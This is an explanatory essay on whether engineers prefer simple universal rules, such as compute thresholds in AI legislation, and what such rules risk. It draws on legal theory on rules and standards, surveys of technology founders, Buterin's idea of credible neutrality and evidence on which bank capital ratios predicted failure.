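# Engineers' preference for simple universal rules and its risks in AI governance

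## What a simple universal rule is and how it works

A simple universal rule has few inputs, treats every case alike and leaves little to an official's judgement. Examples include one speed limit for every road and an equal payment to every citizen. Technologists have proposed many such rules, including programs that carry out a contract without a court and a basic income without a means test. In AI governance, which covers the laws, standards and company practices that steer how people build and use AI, they have proposed numerical limits on the most capable models. The usual alternative is discretion, where a person or body decides each case on its facts.

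The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, contains both a simple rule and a provision that requires judgment. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the July 2026 version covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Engineers can tell whether the bill covers their company by counting the operations. Another section allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model after a written finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Counting can't settle whether a model presents such a risk, so someone has to examine the model and weigh the evidence. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists it among three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

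The 10²⁶ in the bill is an amount of training compute, the total number of operations that computers perform to train a model. Engineers often measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is a total rather than a speed, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, roughly 10,000 of those chips would need a year to perform 10²⁶ operations.

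Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Developers track its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text kept out of the training data, so lower is better. They then refine the model on narrower material and through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers or completed tasks. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put the compute for this refinement at usually around 1% of the pretraining total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. But they also cited estimates that such improvements could increase a model's abilities as much as five to twenty times more training compute would.

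### Three properties that people run together

Someone who calls a rule simple may mean that it has few inputs, that it treats everyone the same, or that it applies without anyone having to make a decision. A rule can have any one of these properties without the other two.

Under the old rule of primogeniture, the eldest son inherits the estate, so a family needs to know only the children's sex and birth order to identify the heir. But the rule treats siblings very differently, and executors and courts have to carry it out. The law of negligence holds everyone to the same duty of reasonable care, but a court may consider almost any circumstance of an accident, and no one is held liable until a judge or jury decides. An airline's pricing software sets fares without a clerk, but it uses dozens of inputs and charges two people in the same row different amounts.

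A compute threshold has the first two properties but lacks the third, since somebody must count the operations, report the total and check the report. Legislators also sometimes choose to give up part of the first two. The FRONTIER Act places heavier duties on a developer with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, and still heavier duties when those figures exceed $5 billion and $10 billion respectively. The same formula applies to every company, but it adds revenue and spending as inputs and deliberately places heavier duties on richer developers.

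### Rules and standards

Lawyers draw a related distinction between rules and standards. The usual economic account, by Louis Kaplow of Harvard Law School, distinguishes them by when the law gets its content. Legislators decide the content of a rule before anyone acts, but leave the content of a standard for a judge or official to decide afterwards. In his example of water pollution, a rule lists the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard forbids the release of "hazardous substances" and a court decides later whether a particular substance was hazardous.

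Each has its own costs. Rules usually cost more to create, as Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains, because someone has to gather the information and make the decisions in advance. Standards cost more to use: people have to guess how a court will read them, and the court has to do the work afresh. It follows that the number of cases matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule takes 1,000 hours to write and one hour to apply to each case, while a standard takes 100 hours to write and ten hours per case. The rule saves nine hours a case and recovers its extra 900 hours of drafting at the hundredth. More generally, a rule is cheaper once

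n × (s − r) > R − S,

where n is the number of cases, R and S are the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and r and s are the costs of applying each of them once. Frequent and similar cases favour a rule. Where cases are rare and unlike one another, drafters would spend most of their effort on situations that never arise, and a standard is cheaper.

Few companies train models at the 10²⁶ scale, so the number of cases alone is a weak reason for a rule there. Kaplow's other consideration probably matters more, which is that people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can easily work out beforehand what it requires. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that a developer can estimate training compute before the training run begins.

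In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (1997) separates when a law's content is settled from how precise the law is, meaning how many distinctions it draws. Rules are therefore not always simpler than standards. A tax code is a set of rules, but it is far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked what tax a person ought to pay. In an ordinary negligence case over a modest sum, nobody commissions expert studies, and the court applies an open-ended standard rather crudely. A simple universal rule involves two choices, to settle the content early and to draw few distinctions, and a critic may object to one without objecting to the other.

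The difference between rules and standards is also a matter of degree. If everyone knows that a court will follow a recent government study of hazardous substances, Kaplow counts the standard as nearly a rule. Conversely, a rule can resemble a standard. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes a possible AI rule that would require developers to evaluate a frontier system "for dangerous model capabilities" before releasing it. This has the form of a rule, but much of its content is undecided until someone lists the dangerous capabilities and describes an adequate evaluation.

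### From goal to revision

A rule-maker starts with a goal and picks a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the goal. Someone then measures the proxy and compares the result with a threshold, the number at which obligations begin. The next steps are enforcement, appeals by people who think the result is wrong, and revision of the rule as circumstances change. Most of this work, from measuring to hearing appeals, is implementation. The table compares a compute law with an ordinary means-tested benefit.

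| Link | Compute law | Means-tested benefit | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Prevent catastrophes involving AI | Keep families out of hardship | Omission: the goal leaves out a harm that matters |
| Proxy | Training compute | Declared income | Divergence: proxy and goal come apart |
| Measurement | Count of operations | Pay slips and tax records | Miscount |
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations | Monthly income limit | Misplacement: cases fall on the wrong side |
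| Enforcement | Audits and fines | Staff who check claims and pay | Neglect: nobody acts on the rule |
| Appeal | Hearing for the developer | Tribunal for the claimant | Uncorrected error |
| Revision | A new number | Yearly adjustment for prices | Obsolescence |

If a rule's definition leaves out a kind of harm, the omission is hard to repair later. The FRONTIER Act's summary defines catastrophic risk by a threshold of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This definition excludes harm that builds up over thousands of small incidents, however large the total. Better measurement or enforcement can't change that, though legislators may have good reason to leave such harm to other laws.

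Compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk. Definitions built in layers like this are especially likely to drift away from their purpose, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. One cause is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its link to the goal once people stand to gain or lose from it. For example, a school that earns money for exam results may teach the exam and neglect the subject.

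Researchers have since given the law a mathematical form. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version, in which pushing the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong version, in which it harms the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses the same set-up, in which the goal G equals the measure M plus a gap ξ (G = M + ξ). Both papers consider only the cases in which M exceeds a threshold m, and examine what happens to G as m rises. If G stays correlated with M and its average climbs towards its maximum, the measure is still informative and Goodhart's law does not hold. If the average of G falls instead, the law holds in its strong form. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, which describes how often extreme gaps occur. When extreme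 gaps are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from cases where the measure and the goal are far apart.

Goodhart's law is a tendency, and whether it holds depends on the particular measure. The mathematics also describes people who try to raise a measure, whereas a developer under a compute threshold has reason to keep its compute low, so the result applies to compute thresholds only by analogy.

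*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant that is more useful for finding the fault in a given rule. The measure and the goal may differ from the outset, as when two models trained with equal compute are not equally dangerous. Their relationship may change at extreme values. They may be correlated without one causing the other, so that changing the measure does not advance the goal. Or someone may game the measure, for instance by stopping a training run just short of the compute limit and making up the difference another way.

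Compute is easier to measure than most things, but Heim and Koessler found no standard method in 2024. They advised regulators to count only pretraining. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, also counts later refinement and the production of artificial training data. A model that uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations in pretraining and a further 14% in refinement would fall below a threshold of 10²⁵ on the first method and above it on the second. Heim and Koessler thought the exact method was not critical, because pretraining compute was growing about fourfold a year. That reasoning is fair for models far from the threshold, but less so for those close to it.

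A rule that depends on the meaning of a word is harder to apply than one that counts operations. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report.

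Wherever the threshold lies, it will put some cases on the wrong side. An exclusion error is a failure to reach someone or something the programme is meant for, such as a hungry family that gets no benefit or a dangerous model the law does not cover. An inclusion error is the opposite, such as a payment to a family that does not need it or a heavy duty on a harmless model. With the same proxy, moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Adding a second test involves a similar trade-off, and which error it reduces can depend on whether the tests are joined by "or" or "and". One draft of a Californian bill, SB 1047, covered models above a compute threshold *or* with equivalent performance, which guarded against exclusion errors. The final text covered models that were above a compute threshold *and* cost more than $100 million to train, which guarded against inclusion errors.

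The burden of an inclusion error depends on what the rule requires of models above the threshold. If crossing the threshold only triggers a closer examination, a harmless model creates some paperwork for its developer and takes some of the regulator's time. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute mainly as an initial filter and leaving most decisions about safeguards to later evaluation.

Enforcement depends on staff and money, which seldom appear in the rule itself. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework that would require each frontier model to be evaluated before release by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep pace with them. The FRONTIER Act may have a similar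 problem. It gives nearly all its responsibilities to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, but the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* finds that the bill does little to set up the office beyond defining it. Another draft bill, the GAAIA, authorised $100 million a year for three years and special pay for technical experts. Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day will not deter much if nobody has the staff to find the violations.

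Appeals bring judgement back into even the simplest numerical rule. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" and so classes it as a model with systemic risk, as the European Commission's *Article 51* page shows. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The developer must prove this, and officials decide whether its arguments are "sufficiently substantiated". By contrast, at a hearing on an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce must justify the order. Without appeals, a rule's errors go uncorrected, but if the rule is too easy to contest, officials may end up deciding case by case.

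The last step is revising the threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms have effectively doubled developers' compute budgets about every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model in three years with a sixteenth of the compute, and an unchanged threshold would not cover the new model. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise the threshold. Models above it may turn out to pose little risk, and cheaper computing may bring many small developers within reach of the rule. An agency can usually make such changes faster than a legislature, though a number in a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court. The EU's law requires the Commission to raise or lower its threshold when necessary. The July summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions only a power to raise the number.

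## Whether engineers prefer such rules

The belief that engineers like simple rules rests mostly on a few well-known proposals. No published study appears to have asked engineers and other people to choose between a fixed rule and an official's judgement for the same policy problem. The closest evidence comes from surveys of what people in the technology industry want from government, an argument about what computer science teaches, and small studies of how engineering students cope with ambiguity.

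### What technology founders want from government

*Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2019) reports a February 2017 survey of people who had founded or led technology companies. The researchers contacted 4,245 people listed in Crunchbase, a database of the industry. Of these, 691 (16%) replied, and the researchers analysed the 603 who were US citizens or residents. For comparison, they also surveyed 1,152 donors to the two main parties and 1,636 members of the public.

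The founders supported redistribution about as strongly as Democrats did: 76% wanted higher taxes on people earning over $250,000 a year, and 82% supported universal health care even if it meant raising taxes. On regulation they were close to Republican donors: 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers, 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence, and 70% opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis. Given four combinations of views, 60% of founders chose a government that taxes the wealthy to fund social programmes but does not tightly regulate business. In the other groups, between 21% (Republican donors) and 36% (Democrats in the general public) chose it.

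Someone with these views might well like an equal payment to every citizen, which several technology leaders have proposed, but the researchers never asked about simplicity. A founder who wants less regulation may dislike clear rules and official discretion equally. One answer is evidence against a preference for universal rules, since 75% of founders supported federal spending on programmes that benefit only the poor, which require someone to decide who qualifies.

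Founders are also a poor sample of engineers, because many never trained as engineers and most engineers never start a company. The researchers' survey of Stanford undergraduates came closer to sampling engineers. In it, 57% of computer science students chose the founders' combination of redistribution and light regulation, compared with 39% of biology students. But the computer science students resembled other Democrats in their views on labour unions.

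Employees may see things differently from founders. *People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019) surveyed 1,010 technology workers in the United Kingdom, including designers and product managers as well as engineers. It found that 45% thought their sector had too little regulation, and that respondents chose government regulation more often than any other way to hold companies accountable for the effects of their products. Those working in AI preferred company policies. Nationality may explain some of the contrast with the founders. *Let this sink in* (Be'ery, Epstein and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2025) used international surveys and found that technology workers in other countries tend to share the cultural liberalism of their American counterparts, but not their economic views. It also found that software developers hold more extreme preferences than other people in the industry,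 so an industry-wide average may not reflect engineers' views.

The founders' survey is also nearly ten years old. Malhotra (2023) suspected in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* that technology elites had since moved right on some newer issues, but had no survey evidence for it.

### What computer science teaches

Training could produce a preference for simple rules even if engineers start out no different from anyone else. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) make a similar argument about researchers who try to build fair prediction software. In a typical first class, computer science students learn abstraction, which means describing a system only by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them. They also learn modular design, which means building self-contained parts that other programmers can reuse. These habits work well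 for software. A program can sort a list of surnames the same way as a list of prices. But in a court or a welfare office, the context a programmer leaves out may determine whether the result is fair.

Selbst and colleagues describe five traps that follow from this. They draw most of their examples from courts that use software to score defendants, but each trap has a counterpart in rule-making generally.

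| Trap | Mistake | Example in governance |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Modelling only part of the system that produces the result | A city sets a cut-off for releasing defendants and ignores how often judges overrule it |
| Portability | Reusing a solution in a setting it does not fit | A regulator applies a compute threshold for language models to biological models |
| Formalism | Treating a formula as the whole meaning of a contested idea | An employer treats a hiring ratio as proof that it does not discriminate |
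| Ripple effect | Ignoring how people respond to the system | Arrested people learn which answers lower their risk scores |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the best solution must involve technology | A court buys better scoring software when it could release most people accused of non-violent crimes |

The hiring ratio in the table is a real rule, and its history supports the argument fairly well. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission compares the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the women's rate is 60% of the men's, which is below the commission's guideline of 80%. In law, this comparison is only a first step. The employer can answer that its test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicant can respond that the employer refused an equally effective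 alternative that discriminates less. Computer scientists turned the guideline into a mathematical measure of bias that leaves out these later steps.

This is limited evidence about engineers in general. Selbst and colleagues describe a professional culture from the inside, and they do not measure how common the habit is or compare engineers with other professions, such as economists, who also learn to strip a problem down to a few variables. Several of them work in computer science, so the training evidently doesn't stop people from noticing what it leaves out. Nor has anyone settled whether training causes the habit. Be'ery, Epstein and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, in *How Do Tech-Workers' Values and Politics Evolve?*, call it an unanswered question whether technology workers' distinctive values come from education and work or from the kind of people who enter the field. To find out, they are using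 a German survey that follows the same people over many years.

### Rules that a machine has to carry out

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, gives a more practical reason for exact rules. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record maintained by many computers, and it can run programs that hold and move money. In Conversations with Tyler's *Vitalik Buterin on Cryptoeconomics and Markets in Everything* (2018), Buterin explained that the rules of such a system must be exact by a programmer's standards, which are much stricter than a judge's. He gave the example of bribery, which a legislature can forbid while leaving the courts to decide what counts as a bribe. A programmer can't write that ban into the system, because there is no simple way to define a bribe and people can pay one outside the system, where the program can't detect it.

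Punishment has similar limits. Users are anonymous, so if someone has deposited 70 ether (Ethereum's currency), the worst the system can do is take it. Nobody can jail that person or stop them from coming back under another name.

On this account, engineers prefer such rules because of the medium they work in, and temperament has little to do with it. A lawyer designing rules for Ethereum would face the same constraints, and an engineer might be happy with a vague standard if there were a court to apply it.

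Buterin's point explains why such rules are exact, but not why they would be simple. A computer can apply thousands of conditions as easily as one. *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language for legislation, confines itself to areas of law that don't generally call for human judgement. One area it tackles is tax law, which is convoluted enough to require considerable training.

Turning a law into code is also harder than it looks. In an experiment that the Oxford Uehiro Centre describes, researchers gave 52 programmers the recorded speeds of a car on an hour-long commute. Working alone, each wrote a program to count speeding violations and issue mock tickets. Robohub reports that even this rule required choices nobody had expected, such as whether a minute above the limit is one violation or sixty. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*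 (2025) warns that programmers may each implement the same legal provision slightly differently, so that people subject to one law end up under several versions of it. According to *Code-ifying the Law*, by Escher, Bilik and colleagues, flawed translations of law into software have ended children's healthcare and led to fraud charges against innocent people.

Some enthusiasts for coded law also see value in the ambiguity of ordinary language. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes writing AI governance as executable code, yet it calls this ambiguity a feature because context can then carry part of the message.

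### Whether engineers dislike ambiguity

If engineers have an unusual need for clear answers, psychological tests should detect it. *Tolerance of ambiguity* compares 216 engineering students with 189 students of other subjects at a historically Black university in the United States. The students marked 20 statements as true or false, including "Practically every problem has a solution". The engineering students gave the tolerant answer 45% of the time and the others 41%. The difference was not statistically significant, and it ran against the stereotype that engineers are less tolerant of ambiguity.

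The two groups did not differ significantly on the statement closest to a preference for rules, "Nothing gets accomplished in this world unless you stick to some basic rules". The engineers' average score also did not change between the early and later years of the degree, which does not fit well with the idea that training makes them less tolerant. On individual statements, older engineering students agreed more often that people must stick to basic rules, but they were also more willing to work on problems without a clear-cut answer.

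This result doesn't support a strong conclusion. The study covers one university and compares different students at one point in time. Most of the engineers were men and most of the others were women, so any difference between the groups could reflect sex rather than subject. A person can also enjoy open-ended engineering problems and still want tax law to be precise.

Research on practising engineers also gives the stereotype little support. In interviews, engineering students reacted badly to ambiguous problems, while professionals seemed to accept them as an ordinary part of the job. *Engineering Education and The State* (2026) treats tolerance for ambiguity as a foundation of professional practice, since engineers must work with incomplete information and competing interests.

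### Other explanations

Commercial interest could also explain the founders' views, and Broockman told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that he was sure it accounted for at least some of them. To test how much it explained, he and his colleagues asked half the founders whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand is high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Uber's practice seemed fair to 93% and the florists' to 96%, although founders don't profit from higher flower prices. Most Democrats and Republicans in the public called the florists unfair. Self-interest therefore doesn't fully explain the founders' views on markets. But those views are hard to describe as a preference for simple universal rules, because a single fare for everyone at all hours would be such a rule, and the founders overwhelmingly defended fares that vary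 with demand.

Distrust of the state fits somewhat better. More founders disagreed than agreed that government generally runs social programmes for the poor well, and founders preferred private management of them. People who expect officials to perform badly have reason to like rules that leave officials little to do. This distrust may be largely American, however, since Be'ery and colleagues found that the anti-establishment views of American technology workers did not carry over to other countries either. Distrust can also extend to companies. Buterin told Cowen in an interview that he valued blockchains partly because their builders can credibly commit not to exploit a monopoly later.

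Engineers also often work at a scale where rules are cheaper, by Kaplow's comparison of costs. If a program has users in a hundred countries, its developers can't refer each dispute to an official, and no single court has authority over all the users. An engineer who has spent years on such problems might keep the habit of relying on rules even when cases are few and dissimilar, as with the most advanced AI models, though this is a guess.

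The examples used to show that engineers prefer simple rules may also be unrepresentative. Malhotra points out that reading Silicon Valley's leading thinkers turns up many idiosyncratic ideologies, which may or may not affect policy. Critics of technocracy, such as the economist Glen Weyl, can point to vivid cases, but these may stand out partly because simple proposals are easier to remember than complicated ones. Such impressions can mislead. Only 24% of founders agreed with a description of libertarian philosophy, compared with 44% of Democrats in the general public, even though founders are popularly seen as libertarian.

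People who aren't engineers also propose and adopt such rules. The economist Milton Friedman wanted the central bank to increase the money supply by a fixed percentage every year. In the Maastricht Treaty, European governments agreed to a reference limit of 3% of national income for budget deficits. Officials wrote the 80% guideline on hiring, and legislators put compute thresholds into law.

One survey hints at a difference between officials and technologists. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found majority support for many specific measures, including stricter data privacy rules (80%) and bias audits of AI used in employment decisions (52%). A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without a means test, was the only proposal to meet strong opposition, with 58% against. But the officials may have objected to its cost, and the researchers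 did not ask engineers the same questions.

### How strong the premise is

The evidence that engineers prefer simple universal rules by temperament is weak. The one direct comparison of their tolerance for ambiguity found no significant difference, and the large survey of founders measured something else. The case that their work favors such rules is more convincing, because people who write rules for software must settle the content in advance, and people who handle millions of similar cases save money by doing so. It is unknown how often they then recommend the same approach to governments.

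It would not be difficult to test directly whether engineers prefer fixed rules. Researchers could give engineers, economists, lawyers and civil servants the same policy problems, vary how many cases each problem involves and who will enforce the answer, and see who chooses a fixed rule. If engineers still chose one more often when cases were few and a competent official was available, that would support the critics' claim. For now, the proposer's profession is a poor guide to whether a compute threshold will work.

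## The case for simple universal rules

Outsiders can check a simple universal rule for favouritism. Its defenders also say it works better in new circumstances, costs less to enforce and gives lobbyists fewer clauses to rewrite. Much of this is reasoning from principle, but researchers have compared a simple rule with a more elaborate one in bank regulation.

### Rules that outsiders can check

Buterin (2020) observes that many people object when a government spends 5% of national income on projects or industries it has chosen, yet accept the same government's enforcement of property rights, which reallocates far more wealth. He suspects they are reacting to whether a system favours particular people, and whether they can tell. He calls a mechanism credibly neutral if anyone who looks at its design can easily see that it does not discriminate for or against specific people. A mechanism here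 is a set of rules, such as an auction, an election or a patent system, that turns many people's actions into a decision.

A government that grants a 20-year monopoly to any inventor is following a credibly neutral rule, although officials still have to decide what counts as an invention. If it instead appoints a committee to share out $1 billion among cancer researchers, the process isn't credibly neutral, because outsiders have to take the committee's fairness on trust, even if it is fair.

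Buterin gives four rules for building a credibly neutral mechanism:

1. Don't write specific people or specific outcomes into it.
2. Publish the rules, and let anyone verify that the mechanism follows them.
3. Keep it simple.
4. Don't change it too often.

The third rule matters because each adjustable number gives drafters another way to hide a privilege. If a tax formula has fifty numbers that interact, someone who wants to favour one company can probably find settings that do so without naming it. This is much harder with one or two numbers. A legislator could still favour a broad group, such as the rich, but would struggle to single out a friend. Favouritism is also harder when a rule stays in place for a long time, since nobody knows exactly who will benefit from it in ten years. The fourth rule is needed because each amendment lets the drafters use up-to-date knowledge of who stands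 to gain.

Neutrality also has to be common knowledge. Each participant must see that the mechanism is fair and know that the others see it too, or they will worry that the others are about to abandon it. Buterin therefore wants the fairness to be obvious even to a relatively uneducated observer who has heard hostile propaganda. The argument is strong when rivals must rely on the same arrangement, as competing AI developers would under a shared limit. It is weaker when a rule covers only a few parties and the drafters can identify them. A compute threshold doesn't mention any company by name, but if only five companies train models near the threshold, whoever sets it can choose which of them it covers.

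Buterin accepts that a mechanism can be "credibly neutral and terrible", as critics often say of patents. He also thinks it a mistake to refuse every policy that can't be completely neutral. Blockchains, for example, reward "miners", who supply the computing power that keeps the record secure, by a formula that treats them all alike, though it still favours people with cheap electricity. No comparable formula identifies good software developers, so they often get nothing, and Buterin doubts that the last 20% of miners contribute more than the developers do. He would accept an imperfectly neutral policy for a time, perhaps with an expiry date.

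### Rules that fit the past too closely

In *Central Planning as Overfitting*, Buterin and Weyl (2018) judge how interventionist a policy is by counting its "knobs", the settings a planner can adjust. A regulation with ten thousand clauses has a great many knobs, while private property, which restricts almost everyone's behaviour every day, has few because the law assigns each thing to an owner and leaves most other decisions to that person.

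They give some of the same reasons for preferring few settings as Buterin's later essay, and add one from statistics. A model overfits when it matches the accidents of past data so closely that it predicts new cases badly. Social rules can overfit too. If a system has many settings and its designers have little experience, they are likely to choose settings that suit one place and time.

Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, a Bank of England paper, use a standard formula to explain this:

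prediction error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far a method's estimates are from the truth on average. Variance is how much the estimates change depending on which data the researchers happened to have. Noise is error that no method can remove. A simple method usually has more bias, because it ignores real differences between cases, but less variance, because it has less to estimate.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank makes two kinds of loan, which lose 4% and 6% of their value in an average crisis. A regulator wants the bank to set aside enough money to cover these losses, but has to estimate them from past crises. In each crisis, each kind of loan loses either 3 percentage points more or 3 points less than its average, at random and independently of the other.

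One option is to estimate a separate charge for each kind of loan. After one crisis, each estimate has no bias and a variance of 9 (3 squared). Another is to apply the average of all recorded losses to both kinds. That charge will centre on 5%, which is one point off for each kind of loan, so its squared bias is 1. But it uses twice as many observations, which halves the variance to 4.5. Its total error is therefore 5.5, compared with 9 for separate charges. The noise is the same either way, so the table omits it.

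| Crises on record | Error with separate charges | Error with one charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.45 |

The single charge is better until the regulator has seen five crises. If there were ten kinds of loan, five averaging 4% and five averaging 6%, it would be better until the ninth crisis, because the regulator would have to estimate ten separate charges from the same short history.

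In practice, the detailed method can need far more data than anyone has. Aikman and colleagues cite a study of investors choosing among 25 assets, in which a method that weighs each asset's past risk and return beat an equal split only with more than 250 years of monthly data. Harry Markowitz, whose work underlies such methods, split his own retirement savings equally. In the speech *The dog and the frisbee*, Bank of England officials Haldane and Madouros (2012) describe simulating prices from a known formula and then forecasting how much the prices would vary. With less than about two years of daily data, a simple model beat even the correct formula, because the correct formula had more numbers to estimate. The correct formula needed about 400 years of data to overtake a much simpler model.

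This seems relevant to AI, since nobody has a long record of AI catastrophes to estimate how much weight a rule should give to compute, autonomy or internet access. But a shortage of data does not make a simple rule accurate. In the loan example, a fixed charge of 1% would have no variance but an average squared error of 17. Aikman and colleagues make the same point with London's daily temperatures over a year. When researchers fitted curves to 30 noisy readings, a moderately flexible curve predicted best. A very flexible curve did badly, and a straight line was too simple to predict well.

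Buterin and Weyl have their own doubts about what counts as simple. Many people call the American electoral system simple because they grew up with it, although it is almost impossible to explain to a foreigner. A critic can also argue that a one-line rule hides complexity because its author picked it from millions of candidates to get a particular result. And the common law is complex, built up by judges over thousands of precedents, yet many people who dislike central planning like it. Buterin and Weyl answer that much of its complexity comes from redundancy. Many of its parts serve the same few purposes, so if one part fails or falls into the wrong hands, others can compensate.

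They also accept that people trust complicated things they don't understand, such as aircraft, because planes reliably land safely. But they think simplicity is usually critical to public trust in large social systems, which can rarely be tested repeatedly in this way.

### Enforcement and lobbying

A complicated rule takes more work to apply, even when it leaves nothing to an official's judgement. Haldane and Madouros illustrate this with the Basel Accords, the international agreements on how much capital banks must have. The 1988 agreement was 30 pages long, and a banker could do the calculations with pen and paper. The 2004 version had 347 pages and the 2010 version had 616. For a large bank, the number of calculations rose from single figures to several million. In 1980 the United Kingdom had one financial regulator for roughly every 11,000 people working in finance, and by 2011 it had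 one for every 300.

De Gregorio (2012) replied to the speech in *Comments on The Dog and the Frisbee*, objecting that counting pages and staff does not show that the rules are too complicated. Finance has also become more complicated, and some of the extra regulation may be necessary. The objection is fair, because these counts reflect the burden of detailed rules but not any harm the rules prevented.

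De Gregorio agreed, however, that lobbying makes rules longer. Rulebooks grow largely through exemptions and special cases, and he thought vested interests were behind many of these. Legislators also write long laws to avoid public blame if a crisis begins in an area they left out.

Those pressures apply to simple rules as well. The Volcker rule in the United States can be stated in one sentence, that banks may not trade on their own account, but the consultation document on it ran to 298 pages. Starting with a simple rule makes exemptions easier to spot, but it does not stop people from asking for them. De Gregorio was not optimistic about a short rulebook and hoped for a few simple limits with more detailed regulation around them.

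### Two ways to measure a bank's strength

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have invested plus the profits it has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets, so it treats every asset alike. The risk-weighted ratio divides the same capital by a total in which safer assets count for less.

A hypothetical bank has £4 billion of capital and £100 billion of assets: £50 billion in government bonds, £30 billion in mortgages and £20 billion in business loans. Its leverage ratio is 4%. Under weights like those in the 1988 agreement, the bonds count for none of their value, the mortgages for half and the business loans for all of it. That makes £35 billion of risk-weighted assets and a risk-weighted capital ratio of 11.4%, above the 8% minimum. The table shows what happens if the bank takes more risk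 in one of two ways.

| Bank's position | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4.0% | 11.4% |
| Borrows £40 billion to buy more government bonds | 2.9% | 11.4% |
| Sells £20 billion of bonds and lends the money to businesses | 4.0% | 7.3% |

After borrowing to buy bonds, the bank would lose all its capital if its bonds fell by about 4.5%, compared with 8% before. The risk-weighted ratio does not reflect this added risk, and the leverage ratio does not reflect the move from bonds to business loans. Banks therefore have an incentive to evade each measure in a different way. Regulators originally introduced risk weights because an unweighted limit encourages banks to swap safe assets for risky ones.

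Later versions of the Basel rules let large banks calculate risk weights with their own models. This made the weights more detailed but also gave banks a chance to understate their risks. *Predicting bank failures* (Yang, 2016) cites research by Mariathasan and Merrouche, who found that banks reported less risk after adopting their own models. The effect was stronger among banks with little capital, which had the most to gain from reporting less risk.

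### Which ratio predicted failure

Haldane and Madouros compared the two ratios at about 100 of the world's largest banks, each with more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis that followed, 37 of them failed or needed government intervention. The risk-weighted ratios of these 37 banks did not differ significantly from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a statistically significant difference. The leverage ratio was still the better predictor after they allowed for economic growth and credit. They calculated that a bank would have needed a leverage ratio above 7% to guard against failure in that crisis, compared with the new international minimum of 3%.

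Aikman and colleagues extended this work to 116 banks in 25 countries and tested eleven measures. Forty-two of the banks failed. For each measure, they found the threshold that best separated failures from survivors, giving equal weight to the share of failed banks it flagged and the share of survivors it wrongly flagged. A leverage ratio below 4.15% flagged 74% of the failed banks and 35% of the survivors. On their scale, where −0.5 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the leverage ratio scored −0.20 and the risk-weighted ratio −0.11. The total amount a bank had borrowed from other financial institutions and markets, an equally crude measure, did as well as the leverage ratio and better than more elaborate measures of the risk from such borrowing.

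These results are good evidence for the leverage ratio, but less direct evidence about overfitting. The 2006 figures still used the 1988 rules, which had only a few categories of risk. The comparison was therefore mostly between equal weights and a few crude weights, which can be wrong without being overfitted, rather than between a simple rule and a model with thousands of estimates.

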